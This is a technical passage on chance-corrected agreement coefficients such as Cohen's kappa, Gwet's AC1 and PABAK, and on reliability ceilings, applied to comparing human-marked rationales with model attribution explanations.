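Statisticians who study agreement between raters have been correcting for chance since at least the 1950s. They start from raw agreement, *P*ₒ, the share of cases that both raters put in the same category, and apply the correction formula with a maximum of 1:

coefficient = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ).

*P*ₑ is the chance level, which each coefficient defines differently. To apply a coefficient to explanations, a researcher treats the person and the attribution as two raters who sort every token into "marked" or "unmarked". For the short example, the result ranges from 0.375 to 0.71, depending on the coefficient.

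### Five models of chance agreement

*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers, explains chance agreement by imagining that each rater tosses a coin for every case. The main coefficients differ in what kind of coin they assume:

- **Cohen's kappa** (1960) gives each rater their own weighted coin, which lands on "marked" as often as that rater marked tokens. If the two raters marked shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the tokens, *P*ₑ = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂).
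- **Scott's pi** (1955) gives both raters the same weighted coin. With *p* as the average of *p*₁ and *p*₂, *P*ₑ = *p*² + (1 − *p*)².
- **Krippendorff's alpha** is Scott's pi with a small-sample adjustment, at least for two raters, two categories and no missing data. It imagines drawing two different judgements from the pool of all *M* judgements, which raises the expected disagreement by a factor of *M*/(*M* − 1).
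- **PABAK**, the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa (1993), uses a fair coin, so *P*ₑ is always 0.5 and the coefficient is 2*P*ₒ − 1.
- **Gwet's AC1** assumes that raters toss a coin only when they are unsure. Its formula is *P*ₑ = 2*p*(1 − *p*).

For two annotators, alpha corresponds to Scott's pi because both pool the annotators' rates. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) incorrectly equates it with Cohen's kappa.

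The formula for chance agreement in AC1 is easier to understand as 0.5 × 4*p*(1 − *p*). The 0.5 is the probability that two fair coins match, and 4*p*(1 − *p*) represents the share of cases on which raters guess. This share is 0.64 in the short example but only 0.08 in the long one. AC1 therefore assumes that raters who rarely mark anything are rarely unsure.

| Coefficient | Short: chance | Short: value | Long: chance | Long: value |
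|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | 0.68 | 0.375 | 0.96 | 0.49 |
| Scott's pi | 0.68 | 0.375 | 0.96 | 0.49 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.96 | 0.49 |
| PABAK | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.04 | 0.98 |

Raw agreement is 0.80 in the short example and 0.98 in the long one. Kappa and pi are equal here because the person and the attribution each marked four tokens. The main difference is between the first three coefficients and the last two.

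### The two paradoxes of kappa

In 1990, Feinstein and Cicchetti described two situations in which kappa gives strange results. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, illustrate them with sets of 100 cases that two raters sort into yes and no. The last two columns of the table below also show the agreement on each category separately.

| Set of cases | Both yes | Only first yes | Only second yes | Both no | Raw | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 | Agreement on yes | Agreement on no |
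|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 40 | 9 | 6 | 45 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Mostly yes | 80 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| Nearly all yes | 90 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.90 | −0.05 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Same yes rates | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Different yes rates | 40 | 35 | 5 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

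The first paradox is that kappa can be low when raw agreement is high. The balanced and mostly-yes sets have the same raw agreement, but kappa is 0.70 for the balanced set and 0.32 for the mostly-yes set. When nearly all answers are yes, raw agreement is even higher and kappa is below zero.

The second paradox appears in the bottom two rows, which differ only in how the 40 disagreements are split. Kappa is higher in the last row, although the raters there disagree about how common the category is. One said yes 75 times and the other 45 times.

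Byrt, Bishop and Carlin responded in 1993 with two indices to report alongside kappa. The prevalence index (PI) is the number of joint yeses minus the number of joint noes, divided by the number of cases. The bias index (BI) is the difference between the two kinds of disagreement, also divided by the number of cases. Together they explain both paradoxes:

1. The two raters' yes rates add up to 1 + PI and differ by BI.
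2. Inserting this into Cohen's formula gives *P*ₑ = (1 + PI² − BI²)/2.
3. Kappa is therefore (PABAK − PI² + BI²) / (1 − PI² + BI²).

When one category is much more common than the other, chance agreement rises and kappa falls. A difference in how often the two raters use a category has the opposite effect. Setting both the prevalence index (PI) and the bias index (BI) to zero gives prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK). In the short example, PI is −0.6 and BI is 0, so kappa is (0.60 − 0.36)/(1 − 0.36) = 0.375.

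Scott's pi has no BI term and is 0.17 in both of the bottom rows, so anyone concerned about the second paradox can use pi or alpha. The paradox doesn't arise when an explanation selects as many tokens as the person marked, because BI is then zero.

The first paradox caused the longer dispute. Cicchetti and Feinstein's own remedy was to report agreement on yes and agreement on no separately. If there are *a* joint yeses, *d* joint noes, and *b* and *c* disagreements of each kind, agreement on yes is 2*a*/(2*a* + *b* + *c*), the same formula as token F1, and agreement on no is 2*d*/(2*d* + *b* + *c*). In the short example, agreement is 0.50 on yes and 0.88 on no, and in the long one it is 0.50 and 0.99. Reporting both values shows how much raters agree on each answer, which no single coefficient can do.

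### Is a low kappa wrong?

Gwet objects that kappa's chance term treats every rating as if raters had assigned it at random. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (Moons and Vandervieren, 2025) cites a reply from Kraemer and colleagues that high reliability is hard to achieve with any measure when the cases are nearly all alike. In the set where nearly all answers were yes, each rater said no five times, but no two raters said no about the same case, so these answers give no evidence that the raters can tell a yes from a no.

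*BanTMedQA* (2026), a benchmark of medical questions in Bangla, has almost the same figures. Two raters each approved 95% of the pairs they checked and agreed on 90.4%. Two people who approved 95% at random would agree on 90.5%. Kappa is −0.011, PABAK 0.808 and AC1 0.894. The paper reports all three and explicitly does not claim high chance-corrected agreement. This seems right, because the ratings don't show that the raters would have caught the same bad pairs, even though the approvals may well be correct.

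Other researchers treat such a kappa as a defect of the formula. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms described on social media, found a kappa of 0.000 wherever one annotator had chosen the same answer every time, and took AC1 and raw agreement as evidence of strong reliability. But kappa is always exactly 0 when one annotator's answers are constant and the other's vary, because a constant answer cannot distinguish between cases. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for two attributes. Raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for one attribute and on all 14 for the other. With complete agreement, kappa is 1, or undefined (0/0) if every model got the same score. The second 0.00 must therefore come from a software default or a convention, so it is not evidence against kappa.

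Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, conclude that it might always be appropriate to use AC1. Their three raters classified 57 clinical trials, in one case by whether the trial randomised individuals or communities. Kappa was 0.04 and AC1 was 0.88. Zec and colleagues blamed the paradox for the low kappa, but their counts support it:

- One rater never chose "community", and the other two chose it four and six times.
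- The reported agreement of 0.842 fits these counts only if it means that all three raters agreed on 48 trials.
- The other nine trials must then contain all ten "community" votes, so two raters can have agreed on that label only once.

*A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), which Gwet co-authored, also recommends AC1. Pairs of raters diagnosed personality disorders in 67 patients. For three disorders, one pair agreed on nine of ten patients, with one rater diagnosing a single patient and the other none. Kappa was 0 and AC1 was 0.89. The paper treats AC1's closeness to raw agreement as an advantage. However, chance agreement is highest when one category is rare, and a coefficient that stays close to raw agreement in those cases corrects for very little of it.

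A better argument for AC1 concerns raters who are equally careful whether positives are common or rare. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, simulated annotators who know the right answer but get each decision wrong 10% of the time. When half of the right answers were positive, a Scott-type coefficient averaged 0.63 and AC1 averaged 0.65. When only 20% were positive, the Scott-type coefficient fell to 0.52, while AC1 rose to 0.71. The fall may look unfair, since the annotators were just as careful as before.

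It looks fairer at lower base rates. If 2% of tokens should be marked, the same annotators would correctly mark 1.8% of the text and wrongly mark another 9.8%. Five out of six marked tokens would be mistakes. Pi would be 0.12 and AC1 would be 0.77, and someone reading the highlights would probably find 0.12 the better description.

AC1 also often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa did in simulations by Konstantinidis, Le and Gao (2022). Menzner and Leidner cite these simulations and recommend AC1 when skewed categories and small samples make kappa unstable. This steadiness is useful when AC1 measures the intended quantity well, but some of it may come from AC1's narrow range. If a person and an explanation each mark four of 200 tokens, AC1 cannot fall below about 0.96, even if they have no token in common.

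Menzner and Leidner also report the reply by Vach and Gerke (2023), who argue that AC1 replaces kappa's model of chance rather than repairing it, and so measures something else. The two coefficients have different zero points. In Menzner and Leidner's demonstration, annotators marked 20% of the items independently and at random, and the Scott-type coefficient averaged −0.01, PABAK 0.36 and AC1 0.53.

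When the raters are people, nobody knows how often they guess, so both models of chance are debatable. This is less of a problem for attributions, because researchers can generate uninformative explanations and score them. Kappa averages 0 for a random selection of any fixed size, but AC1 and PABAK do not.

### What AC1 rewards in token marking

The table compares the example attribution with three explanations that nobody would want. Values for the random selection are averages.

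| Explanation | F1, short | Kappa, short | PABAK, short | AC1, short | Kappa, long | PABAK, long | AC1, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example attribution (2 of 4 marks found) | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.96 | 0.979 |
| Four random tokens | 0.20 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.959 |
| Four unmarked tokens | 0 | −0.25 | 0.20 | 0.41 | −0.02 | 0.92 | 0.958 |
| No tokens at all | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.980 |

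In the long example, AC1 is 0.98 for an explanation that missed half of the rationale, and it would be only 0.02 lower for one that missed all of it. In both texts, AC1 is highest for the explanation that selects nothing. PABAK is the same for this empty explanation and the example attribution, because it depends only on raw agreement and each disagrees with the person on four tokens.

Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend Bangdiwala's B, which handled both paradoxes best in their comparison. B treats the squared agreement counts as areas and divides their sum by the area that the raters' totals allow. For tokens, this is (*a*² + *d*²) / (*hk* + (*n* − *h*)(*n* − *k*)), where the person marked *h* of *n* tokens and the explanation selected *k*. B is 0.74 for the short example and 0.98 for the long one, so it has the same drawback as AC1.

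Arguably, agreement on which words are irrelevant is also informative. Moons and Vandervieren call the decision to count such agreement a philosophical premise that each user has to consider. Statisticians have never settled whether to count it, and *A comparison of 71 binary similarity coefficients* lists 18 measures that ignore joint absences and many that include them.

Menzner and Leidner give an example for each side. Suppose people look at a picture that can be seen as a rabbit or a duck and tick the animals they see. Adding elephants and giraffes to the list would raise raw agreement without making the answers about rabbits and ducks any more reliable. Aircraft engineers with a checklist of possible defects also leave nearly every box empty, but each empty box means they checked for that defect and didn't find it. The choice of coefficient therefore depends on whether the raters considered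 each item and whether confirming an absence is as valuable as confirming a presence.

By this test, there is some reason to count the unmarked words in a sentence pair, since an annotator can easily consider all 20 of them. There is much less reason to count most unmarked words in a long film review. Zaidan and colleagues let their annotators skim the plot summary, so they may not have read every unmarked word carefully.

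Even where annotators considered every word, joint rejections add little. Their number is *n* − *h* − *k* + *a*, where *a* is now the number of hits, so the hits determine it once the text length *n* and the selection sizes *h* and *k* are fixed. A method already gets credit for avoiding a plausible wrong word, because it either selects a right word instead or makes a smaller selection with higher precision. The only additional information in the joint rejections is the length of the text, which is needed to calculate how many hits to expect by chance, as kappa does.

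In another example from Menzner and Leidner, three annotators labelled four sentences with 31 possible types of media bias and never used 20 of them. Removing the unused types lowers AC1 from 0.90 to 0.65 and PABAK from 0.83 to 0.52, but leaves the Scott-type coefficient at 0.23. That coefficient stays the same because each type has its own chance level, and a type that nobody used contributes nothing. All tokens in a text, however, share one chance level, so adding unmarked tokens raises kappa, but only up to a limit. Kappa is 0.375 in the short example and 0.49 in the long one.

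### Kappa is chance-corrected F1

Accuracy and token F1 had the same chance-corrected values on both example texts. These values are kappa, and the match is not a coincidence:

1. F1 is 2*a*/(*h* + *k*) and its chance level is 2*hk*/(*n*(*h* + *k*)), so corrected F1 is (2*a* − 2*hk*/*n*) / (*h* + *k* − 2*hk*/*n*).
2. For kappa, *P*ₒ = 1 − (*h* + *k* − 2*a*)/*n* and *P*ₑ = 1 − (*h* + *k*)/*n* + 2*hk*/*n*².
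3. So *P*ₒ − *P*ₑ = (2*a* − 2*hk*/*n*)/*n* and 1 − *P*ₑ = (*h* + *k* − 2*hk*/*n*)/*n*.
4. Dividing one by the other cancels the *n* and gives corrected F1.

This holds for selections of any size, provided that the maximum in the correction is 1. If both selections contain *k* tokens, the formula simplifies to

(*an* − *k*²) / (*k*(*n* − *k*)),

which is (2 × 20 − 16)/(4 × 16) = 0.375 for the short example. Researchers in feature selection know this expression as Kuncheva's index. They use it to check whether an algorithm picks the same features when its training data changes slightly. Alaiz-Rodríguez and Parnell (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Approach to Quantify the Stability of Feature Selection*, describe it as one of the two most widely accepted measures for this, along with the Jaccard index. They also say that such a measure should have a constant value for random subsets. Kuncheva's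 index meets this requirement, whereas raw F1 and Jaccard do not.

Two papers may therefore have measured the same quantity even if one reports kappa and the other reports chance-corrected F1 or Kuncheva's index. Reporting more than one of these coefficients adds no evidence.

### When F1 alone is enough

The second identity concerns long texts. With *b* false alarms, *c* misses and *d* joint rejections, *Better to be in agreement than in bad company*, a comparison of many agreement coefficients, writes kappa as

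kappa = 2(*ad* − *bc*) / ((*a* + *c*)(*c* + *d*) + (*b* + *d*)(*a* + *b*)).

If we divide the top and bottom by *d* and let *d* grow, every term that didn't contain *d* goes to zero, leaving 2*a*/(2*a* + *b* + *c*), which is F1. Kappa therefore approaches F1 from below as a text gains words that neither side marks. In the long example, kappa is 0.49 and F1 is 0.50.

Hripcsak and Rothschild used this limit in 2005 to argue for F1 in tasks such as marking phrases in medical texts, where the number of unmarked items is very large or hard to define. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* suggests rescaling F1 to 2F1 − 1, which makes an F1 of 0.5 the neutral point. This would be a mistake for human rationales, because the short example's F1 of 0.50 would become 0 even though four tokens selected at random score only 0.20.

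The size of the difference follows from the first identity. If *E* is the chance level of F1,

F1 − kappa = *E*(1 − F1) / (1 − *E*).

When both selections have the same size, *E* is the base rate. At the average base rates of the ERASER datasets, an F1 of 0.50 corresponds to a kappa of 0.49 on Evidence Inference, 0.46 on BoolQ, 0.45 on film reviews and 0.31 on e-SNLI.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), two coders read 1,482 posts protesting the withdrawal of the AI model GPT-4o and noted which of ten themes each post contained. The posts correspond to tokens in this example. The table shows six of the themes.

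| Theme | Posts with the theme (coder 1 / coder 2) | AC1 | Kappa | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model seen as more than a tool | 33.0% / 32.7% | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Relief from isolation | 7.4% / 7.9% | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Productivity | 3.7% / 2.6% | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Sharing private life | 1.3% / 1.1% | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Substitute for human contact | 1.8% / 7.7% | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
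| Over-reliance for decisions | 0.1% / 0.0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Kappa and F1 differ by 0.06 for the most common theme and by at most 0.02 for the others. AC1, by contrast, is highest for over-reliance, which one coder found in a single post and the other in none, and lowest for the most common theme, on which the coders agreed well. Lai used AC1 as the primary measure. It averaged 0.93 over the ten themes, while kappa and alpha averaged about 0.51. Because the paper also reports positive agreement for each theme, readers can see which themes the coders could not reliably identify.

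ERASER reports a kappa of 0.618 and an F1 of 0.617 for the BoolQ annotators. The two are nearly equal, as expected when annotators mark few words. But kappa cannot exceed F1 on any single text, so for its average to be higher, the two averages must have been computed differently for some texts, perhaps those where one of the values is undefined.

F1 alone is enough when base rates are around 1% or 2%, because it then differs from kappa by at most about 0.02. It is also enough for ranking methods on the same text with the same *k*, because kappa gives the same order at any base rate. It is not enough for comparing datasets with different base rates or for methods that choose how much to highlight. For example, selecting the entire short text gives an F1 of 0.33 but a kappa of 0.

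### Selections of different sizes

If an explanation selects more or fewer tokens than the person marked, kappa cannot reach 1, because some disagreement is unavoidable. The number of hits cannot exceed the smaller of *h* and *k*, so using that smaller value as the number of hits in the formula for corrected F1 gives the maximum.

| Tokens selected from the short text | Hits | Kappa | Highest possible kappa |
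|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.375 | 1 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| 12 | 4 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Dividing kappa by its maximum shows how well the explanation did given the number of words it selected. This is fair if the researcher imposed the same *k* on every text, because the method did not cause the mismatch in size. If the method chose the size itself, the division hides an error. It would give a perfect score both to the explanation that selected one correct word and missed the other three, and to the one that selected 12 words, including all four correct ones.

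Unequal rates also limit kappa between human coders. In Lai's data, coder 1 found the theme "substitute for human contact" in about 27 posts and coder 2 in about 114. Even if coder 2's posts had included all of coder 1's, kappa would have been only 0.36. The actual value of 0.31 is close to this limit, so the coders mostly disagreed about how broadly to apply the theme. Clearer instructions might fix that, but would be less likely to help if the coders had picked unrelated posts.

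### Marked phrases

James lists several measures that compare marked phrases instead of separate tokens:

- Pairwise span F1 works like IOU F1 but counts only exact matches between two annotators' phrases.
- Gamma, which Mathet and colleagues introduced in 2015, first finds the best alignment between the two sets of phrases. It then measures differences in position and label, and corrects for chance.
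- Boundary edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and shifts needed to turn one person's phrase boundaries into the other's.

Gamma is the closest equivalent of kappa for phrases, because it gives partial credit for near misses and corrects for chance. Boundary edit distance is better suited to tasks where people divide a whole text into segments than to those where they highlight a few phrases. Krippendorff's alpha can also compare whole sets instead of single decisions, using Jaccard or a similar distance, but its chance level comes from comparing sets across different items. This works for a fixed list of labels but not for token positions, since the fifth word of one review is unrelated to the fifth word of another.

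### Why "substantial" does not transfer

Many papers translate a coefficient into words using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* summarises the scale as poor for values of 0 or less, slight up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80 and almost perfect above that. Landis and Koch acknowledged that the cut-offs were arbitrary. Wongpakaran and colleagues list two other scales with different boundaries. A kappa of 0.39 is "fair" according to Landis and Koch but "poor" according to Fleiss.

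Landis and Koch made their scale for kappa, but researchers also apply it to AC1. *A validation study of the 30-day questionnaire*, which checked patients' reports after tonsil surgery, applied the same labels to both coefficients and relied on AC1 and raw agreement where the coefficients differed. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* calls the labels inappropriate for AC1 because AC1 values are not comparable with kappa values.

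*AnyGroundBench* (2026), a benchmark for locating events in videos, shows how much the choice of coefficient can matter. Two annotators checked the quality of its data, and the paper describes AC1 values from 0.78 to 0.95 as substantial to near-perfect agreement. For surgery videos, raw agreement was 83% and AC1 was 0.782. If the annotators had two options, such as acceptable and unacceptable, Scott's pi can be calculated from these two figures, because the chance terms of AC1 and pi add up to 1. Pi would be about 0.23 (0.11 to 0.32, allowing for rounding). The same decisions would then show "substantial" agreement by AC1 but only "slight" or "fair" agreement by pi.

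Labels such as "moderate" can't be compared across base rates either. Suppose an explanation always selects as many words as the person marked, and half of the selected words match. Kappa is 0.49 if people marked 2% of the text, 0.375 if they marked 20% and 0.17 if they marked 40%. On the Landis and Koch scale, these values count as moderate, fair and slight agreement, although F1 is 0.50 in all three cases. With AC1, a random selection of four tokens from the long example would count as almost perfect agreement.

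James notes that F1, gamma and boundary measures have no standard verbal scale, and that conventions for simple categories do not apply directly to marking parts of a text. Reporting the base rate and the score of a random selection next to the coefficient is more informative. Menzner and Leidner add that researchers should choose the coefficient before seeing the results, since the same annotations can produce a low value with one coefficient and a high value with another.

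## Measuring how repeatable each side is and what ceiling this sets

After chance correction, a random selection scores 0 and a perfect match scores 1, but a score of 1 is rarely achievable because two people seldom mark exactly the same words and some attribution methods produce a different ranking on every run. A measurement's reliability is how consistently it gives the same result when repeated with another annotator or another run. If either the human rationales or the model attributions are unreliable, the agreement score will be low even for an explanation that captures what people generally consider important.

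### Three ways to compare annotators

Researchers estimate the reliability of annotators by having several people mark the same texts. They can compare the annotators in pairs, each one with the rest, or each one with a consensus that includes that person's own marks. These comparisons give different figures for the same data. Suppose three people annotate a set of texts and the correlation between any two of them is 0.46. The correlation between one person and the average of the other two is 0.54, because averaging cancels some of the noise. The correlation between one person and the average of all three is 0.80, because a third of that average consists of the person's own marks.

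A majority vote has the same problem. Suppose three people each independently mark a random 20% of the words in a long text. Kappa is about 0 for every pair of people, but about 0.39 between each person and the majority vote, because each person's own mark counts as one of the two votes needed for a majority.

### ERASER's table of human agreement

DeYoung and colleagues report human agreement for six of the seven ERASER datasets and describe it as substantial or better. For three datasets, they compared each annotator with a majority vote that included that annotator's own vote. For the other three, members of the research team marked a sample of documents and compared the result with the existing rationales. The last column below gives an estimate of what two annotators would score against each other.

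| Dataset | Comparison | Documents | Kappa | Token F1 | Estimated F1 between two annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | each of three annotators with their majority | 199 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.4 |
| Movie Reviews | each of two annotators with their majority | 96 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.69 at most |
| e-SNLI | each of three annotators with their majority | 9,807 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| FEVER | team member with existing rationale | 24 | 0.85 | 0.87 | – |
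| MultiRC | team member with existing rationale | 99 | 0.73 | 0.75 | – |
| CoS-E | team member with existing rationale | 100 | 0.62 | 0.65 | – |

The estimates come from the reported precision and recall. With two annotators, a "majority" apparently meant the words both had marked, since average recall was 0.989 and neither annotator can miss a word that both marked. Precision, 0.693, is then the share of one annotator's marks that the other also made, so the average F1 between the two cannot exceed 0.69. The corresponding kappa would be about 0.5 to 0.6, not 0.71.

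At least two of the three annotators must mark a word for it to count as a majority word, so their average recall of majority words on a text cannot fall below 0.67. For BoolQ it was 0.726, which suggests that all three marked fewer than one in five of the majority words. The estimates for BoolQ and e-SNLI are rough because they rely on averages over very different documents, but the published figures certainly overstate how well two people agree.

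The comparisons by team members avoid this inflation but have other weaknesses. Most ERASER rationales consist of whole sentences, so annotators make one decision for all the words in a sentence, and the 24 FEVER documents contain few separate decisions. People who helped build a benchmark may also understand its task better than other annotators. Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, had crowd workers from six demographic groups mark questions from CoS-E. The average F1 between groups was 0.46, well below ERASER's 0.65, even though the comparison included only questions on which all six groups had chosen the same answer. The study's instructions differed from the original ones, which may explain part of the gap.

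### Agreement from checking, training and rules

Published figures are hard to compare without knowing how people produced the marks. *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) reports an alpha of 0.46 that almost certainly measures agreement on labels, though Mihaila lists it as agreement on rationales. Mathew's team call it much higher than in earlier hate speech datasets, which had no highlighted words to compare. The mistake does little harm in this case, because Muscato and colleagues report similar values for the dataset's labels (0.42) and rationales (0.49).

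Three other studies used sentences from the same collection of film reviews, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, but obtained the marks in different ways:

| How people produced the marks | Sentences | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Two people checked highlights that a language model had proposed | 195 | 0.84 (alpha) |
| Two native speakers with linguistic training marked the words, knowing the correct label | 250 | 0.73 (kappa) |
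| Crowd workers from different groups chose a label, then marked the words | 152 | about 0.39 (corrected F1) |

Mihaila reports the value of 0.84 and writes in the main text that two people independently annotated the test sentences, but according to the appendix they checked rationales written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The same procedure gave an alpha of 0.64 on 51 sentences from CoLA. Two people who check the same proposal agree wherever both leave it unchanged. If a model marks 20% of the words and each checker reverses a random 3% of the model's decisions, their kappa is 0.83, even though neither used any judgement. An alpha of 0.84 therefore doesn't show that two people starting from unmarked text would choose the same words.

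Jørgensen and colleagues obtained the kappa of 0.73, as well as 0.71 for the Danish translations and 0.64 for the Italian ones. Their annotators started from unmarked text but knew the label, so they could not disagree about whether a review was positive. The lowest kappa is converted from the average F1 of 0.57 between the groups of Jakobsen and colleagues, whose annotators marked about 30% of the words. That study also excluded disagreements about the label, by counting only sentences on which all groups had chosen the same one, so the gap probably reflects both less careful marking and genuine differences between people.

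Training annotators can also raise agreement. In *X-MuTeST*, Rehman, Kasu and colleagues (2026) had three people mark the hateful words in each Telugu, Hindi and English post. Agreement was initially 61% to 80%. After further guidance sessions, the annotators marked the dataset again, and overall kappa reached 0.81 to 0.85. The Telugu value of 0.81 is puzzling because it should be close to the average of the three pairwise kappas, but it is below all of them (0.83 to 0.88). The higher agreement is useful for training a consistent model, but it describes people who attended the sessions. Other readers may agree with these marks no more than the annotators initially agreed with one another.

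Some annotation rules create agreement even when annotators don't discuss their choices. In neutral pairs, e-SNLI lets annotators mark words only in the second sentence. If a pair has 20 tokens, eight of them in the second sentence, two people who each mark four of those eight at random will have an average kappa of 0.375 over all 20 tokens, but 0 over the eight. It is therefore best to calculate annotator agreement only over words that people were free to mark.

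### Repeating the attribution

The reliability of an attribution depends on what counts as repeating it. Plain gradients are the same each time for a given trained model and input, but retraining the model may change them. Methods such as LIME and SHAP, which usually rely on random sampling, can vary even when the model stays the same. Rerunning the attribution method is enough to test the reliability of explanations for one deployed model, but a claim about a type of model or a training procedure also requires retraining.

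Hwang and colleagues separated these sources of variation by changing the random seed for either training or SHAP's sampling, with five runs each. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on datasets with fewer than 1,000 records, while sampling caused more on datasets with about 45,000. On one of the large datasets, about credit risk, the top feature for the same neural network and input differed in 42.9% of comparisons between runs. A better sampling method reduced this to 32.0%. On the two small datasets, the top feature stayed the same in about 96% of runs or more.

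Fixing the baseline can make an attribution more repeatable but change what it measures. SHAP estimates a feature's influence by replacing features with values from a background sample, which serves as its baseline. When Hwang and colleagues used cluster averages as the background, repeated runs agreed much more closely than with random samples. But for a decision tree on the large credit dataset, the top three features differed by more than the study's threshold from those found with the full training data in 89% of comparisons, versus 6% with random samples.

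Apicella and colleagues compared retrained networks only when they predicted the same class. On tabular data, changing the starting weights generally reduced the overlap between top features more than changing the order of the training data or which units were randomly removed during training. The differences were smaller for images. Accuracy was a poor guide to these changes in overlap. On handwritten digits, it averaged between 95.4% and 95.9% whichever source of randomness varied.

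Both studies used tables or images, and there is less evidence for text. Muscato and colleagues compared the words selected by two versions of a hate speech model, one trained on majority rationales and the other on graded ones. The average intersection-over-union was 0.42 in English and 0.51 in Portuguese. Since the two versions had different training targets, retraining with the same target would probably cause less disagreement.

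Jørgensen and colleagues ran each of their settings three times. For SHAP, the standard deviation of the average AUROC was between 0.4 and 2.1 percentage points. For LIME it was always 0.0, even though the models' accuracy varied between runs. These zeros look more like a rounding problem or a single LIME run than perfect stability. An average over 250 sentences can also stay the same while the attributions for individual sentences change, so measuring the reliability of the attributions requires comparing two runs token by token.

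### The ceiling on a noisy comparison

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman worked out how much unreliable measurements lower a correlation. For human rationales, a token's true value is the share of all possible annotators who would mark it, and one person's mark is that value plus an error. For attributions, the true value is the average over many runs. The argument has three steps:

1. The reliability of a measurement is the share of its variance that comes from differences in the true values. It is also the correlation to expect between two repeats.
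2. If the errors on the two sides are unrelated, they add to the variance of each side but not to the covariance between them.
3. The expected correlation is therefore

observed correlation = true correlation × √(human reliability × attribution reliability).

Since the true correlation cannot exceed 1, the expected observed correlation cannot exceed the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If the reliability is 0.46 for one annotator and 0.80 for the attribution, the ceiling is √(0.46 × 0.80) = 0.61.

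Averaging several annotators raises the ceiling. With *m* annotators, the variance of the true values stays the same while the error variance falls to 1/*m* of its size. This gives the Spearman-Brown formula, where *R* is the reliability of one annotator:

reliability of the average = *mR* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*R*).

For three annotators, this is 1.38/1.92 = 0.72, and the ceiling becomes √(0.72 × 0.80) = 0.76.

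| Annotators | Reliability of their average | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| no limit | 1 | 0.89 |

The first few annotators raise the ceiling most. Averaging the attribution over three runs also raises it, and usually costs much less than hiring annotators. The average increases the attribution's reliability from 0.80 to 0.92, and the ceiling with three annotators from 0.76 to 0.81. If the alpha is 0.49, as for HateXplain rationales, instead of 0.46, the ceiling with a single attribution run is 0.63 for one annotator and 0.77 for three.

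These numbers assume that agreement is measured with Pearson's *r*, and they use alpha as an approximation of the reliability the formula needs. For two annotators who mark the same number of words, kappa equals Pearson's *r* and alpha is very close to it. The approximation gets worse if one annotator marks much more than the other. Pooling texts with very different base rates also makes it worse, because annotators may agree on which texts deserve many marks without agreeing on which words to mark. The ceiling also holds roughly for chance-corrected F1 when both selections are the same size, for the same reason that kappa can stand in for *r*. It does not apply to AUROC or average precision.

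The errors must also be unrelated. If all annotators skip the plot summary because their instructions allow it, the formula counts this habit as part of the true values. If two people check the same proposal, their shared starting point makes the reliability look higher than it is.

Even a good explanation may not reach the ceiling. An attribution reaches it only if its average values are a linear function of the share of people who would mark each word. A method that gives nearly all its weight to one word will stay below the ceiling even if it ranks the words perfectly. The correlation for an individual text can exceed the ceiling by chance, because the formula describes the expected correlation.

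### Dividing by human agreement

It can be misleading to judge a model's score, as many readers do, by comparing it with the human ceiling, the score that one annotator reaches against others. In Brandl and Eberle's data, three people marked words in Wikipedia passages that supported or contradicted claims about climate change, with an average pairwise kappa of 0.36. Of four language models asked to name the relevant words, the best reached 0.24. Dividing 0.24 by 0.36 gives 0.67, which could be misread as meaning that the model is two thirds as good as a person.

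However, the human score measures agreement between one annotator and another, while the model's score measures agreement between its explanation and the combined marks of all three annotators. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of three such annotators has a reliability of about 0.63, so a perfectly repeatable explanation could reach √0.63 = 0.79. The model's score of 0.24 is less than a third of that, and it was probably raised by including only passages that the model had classified correctly.

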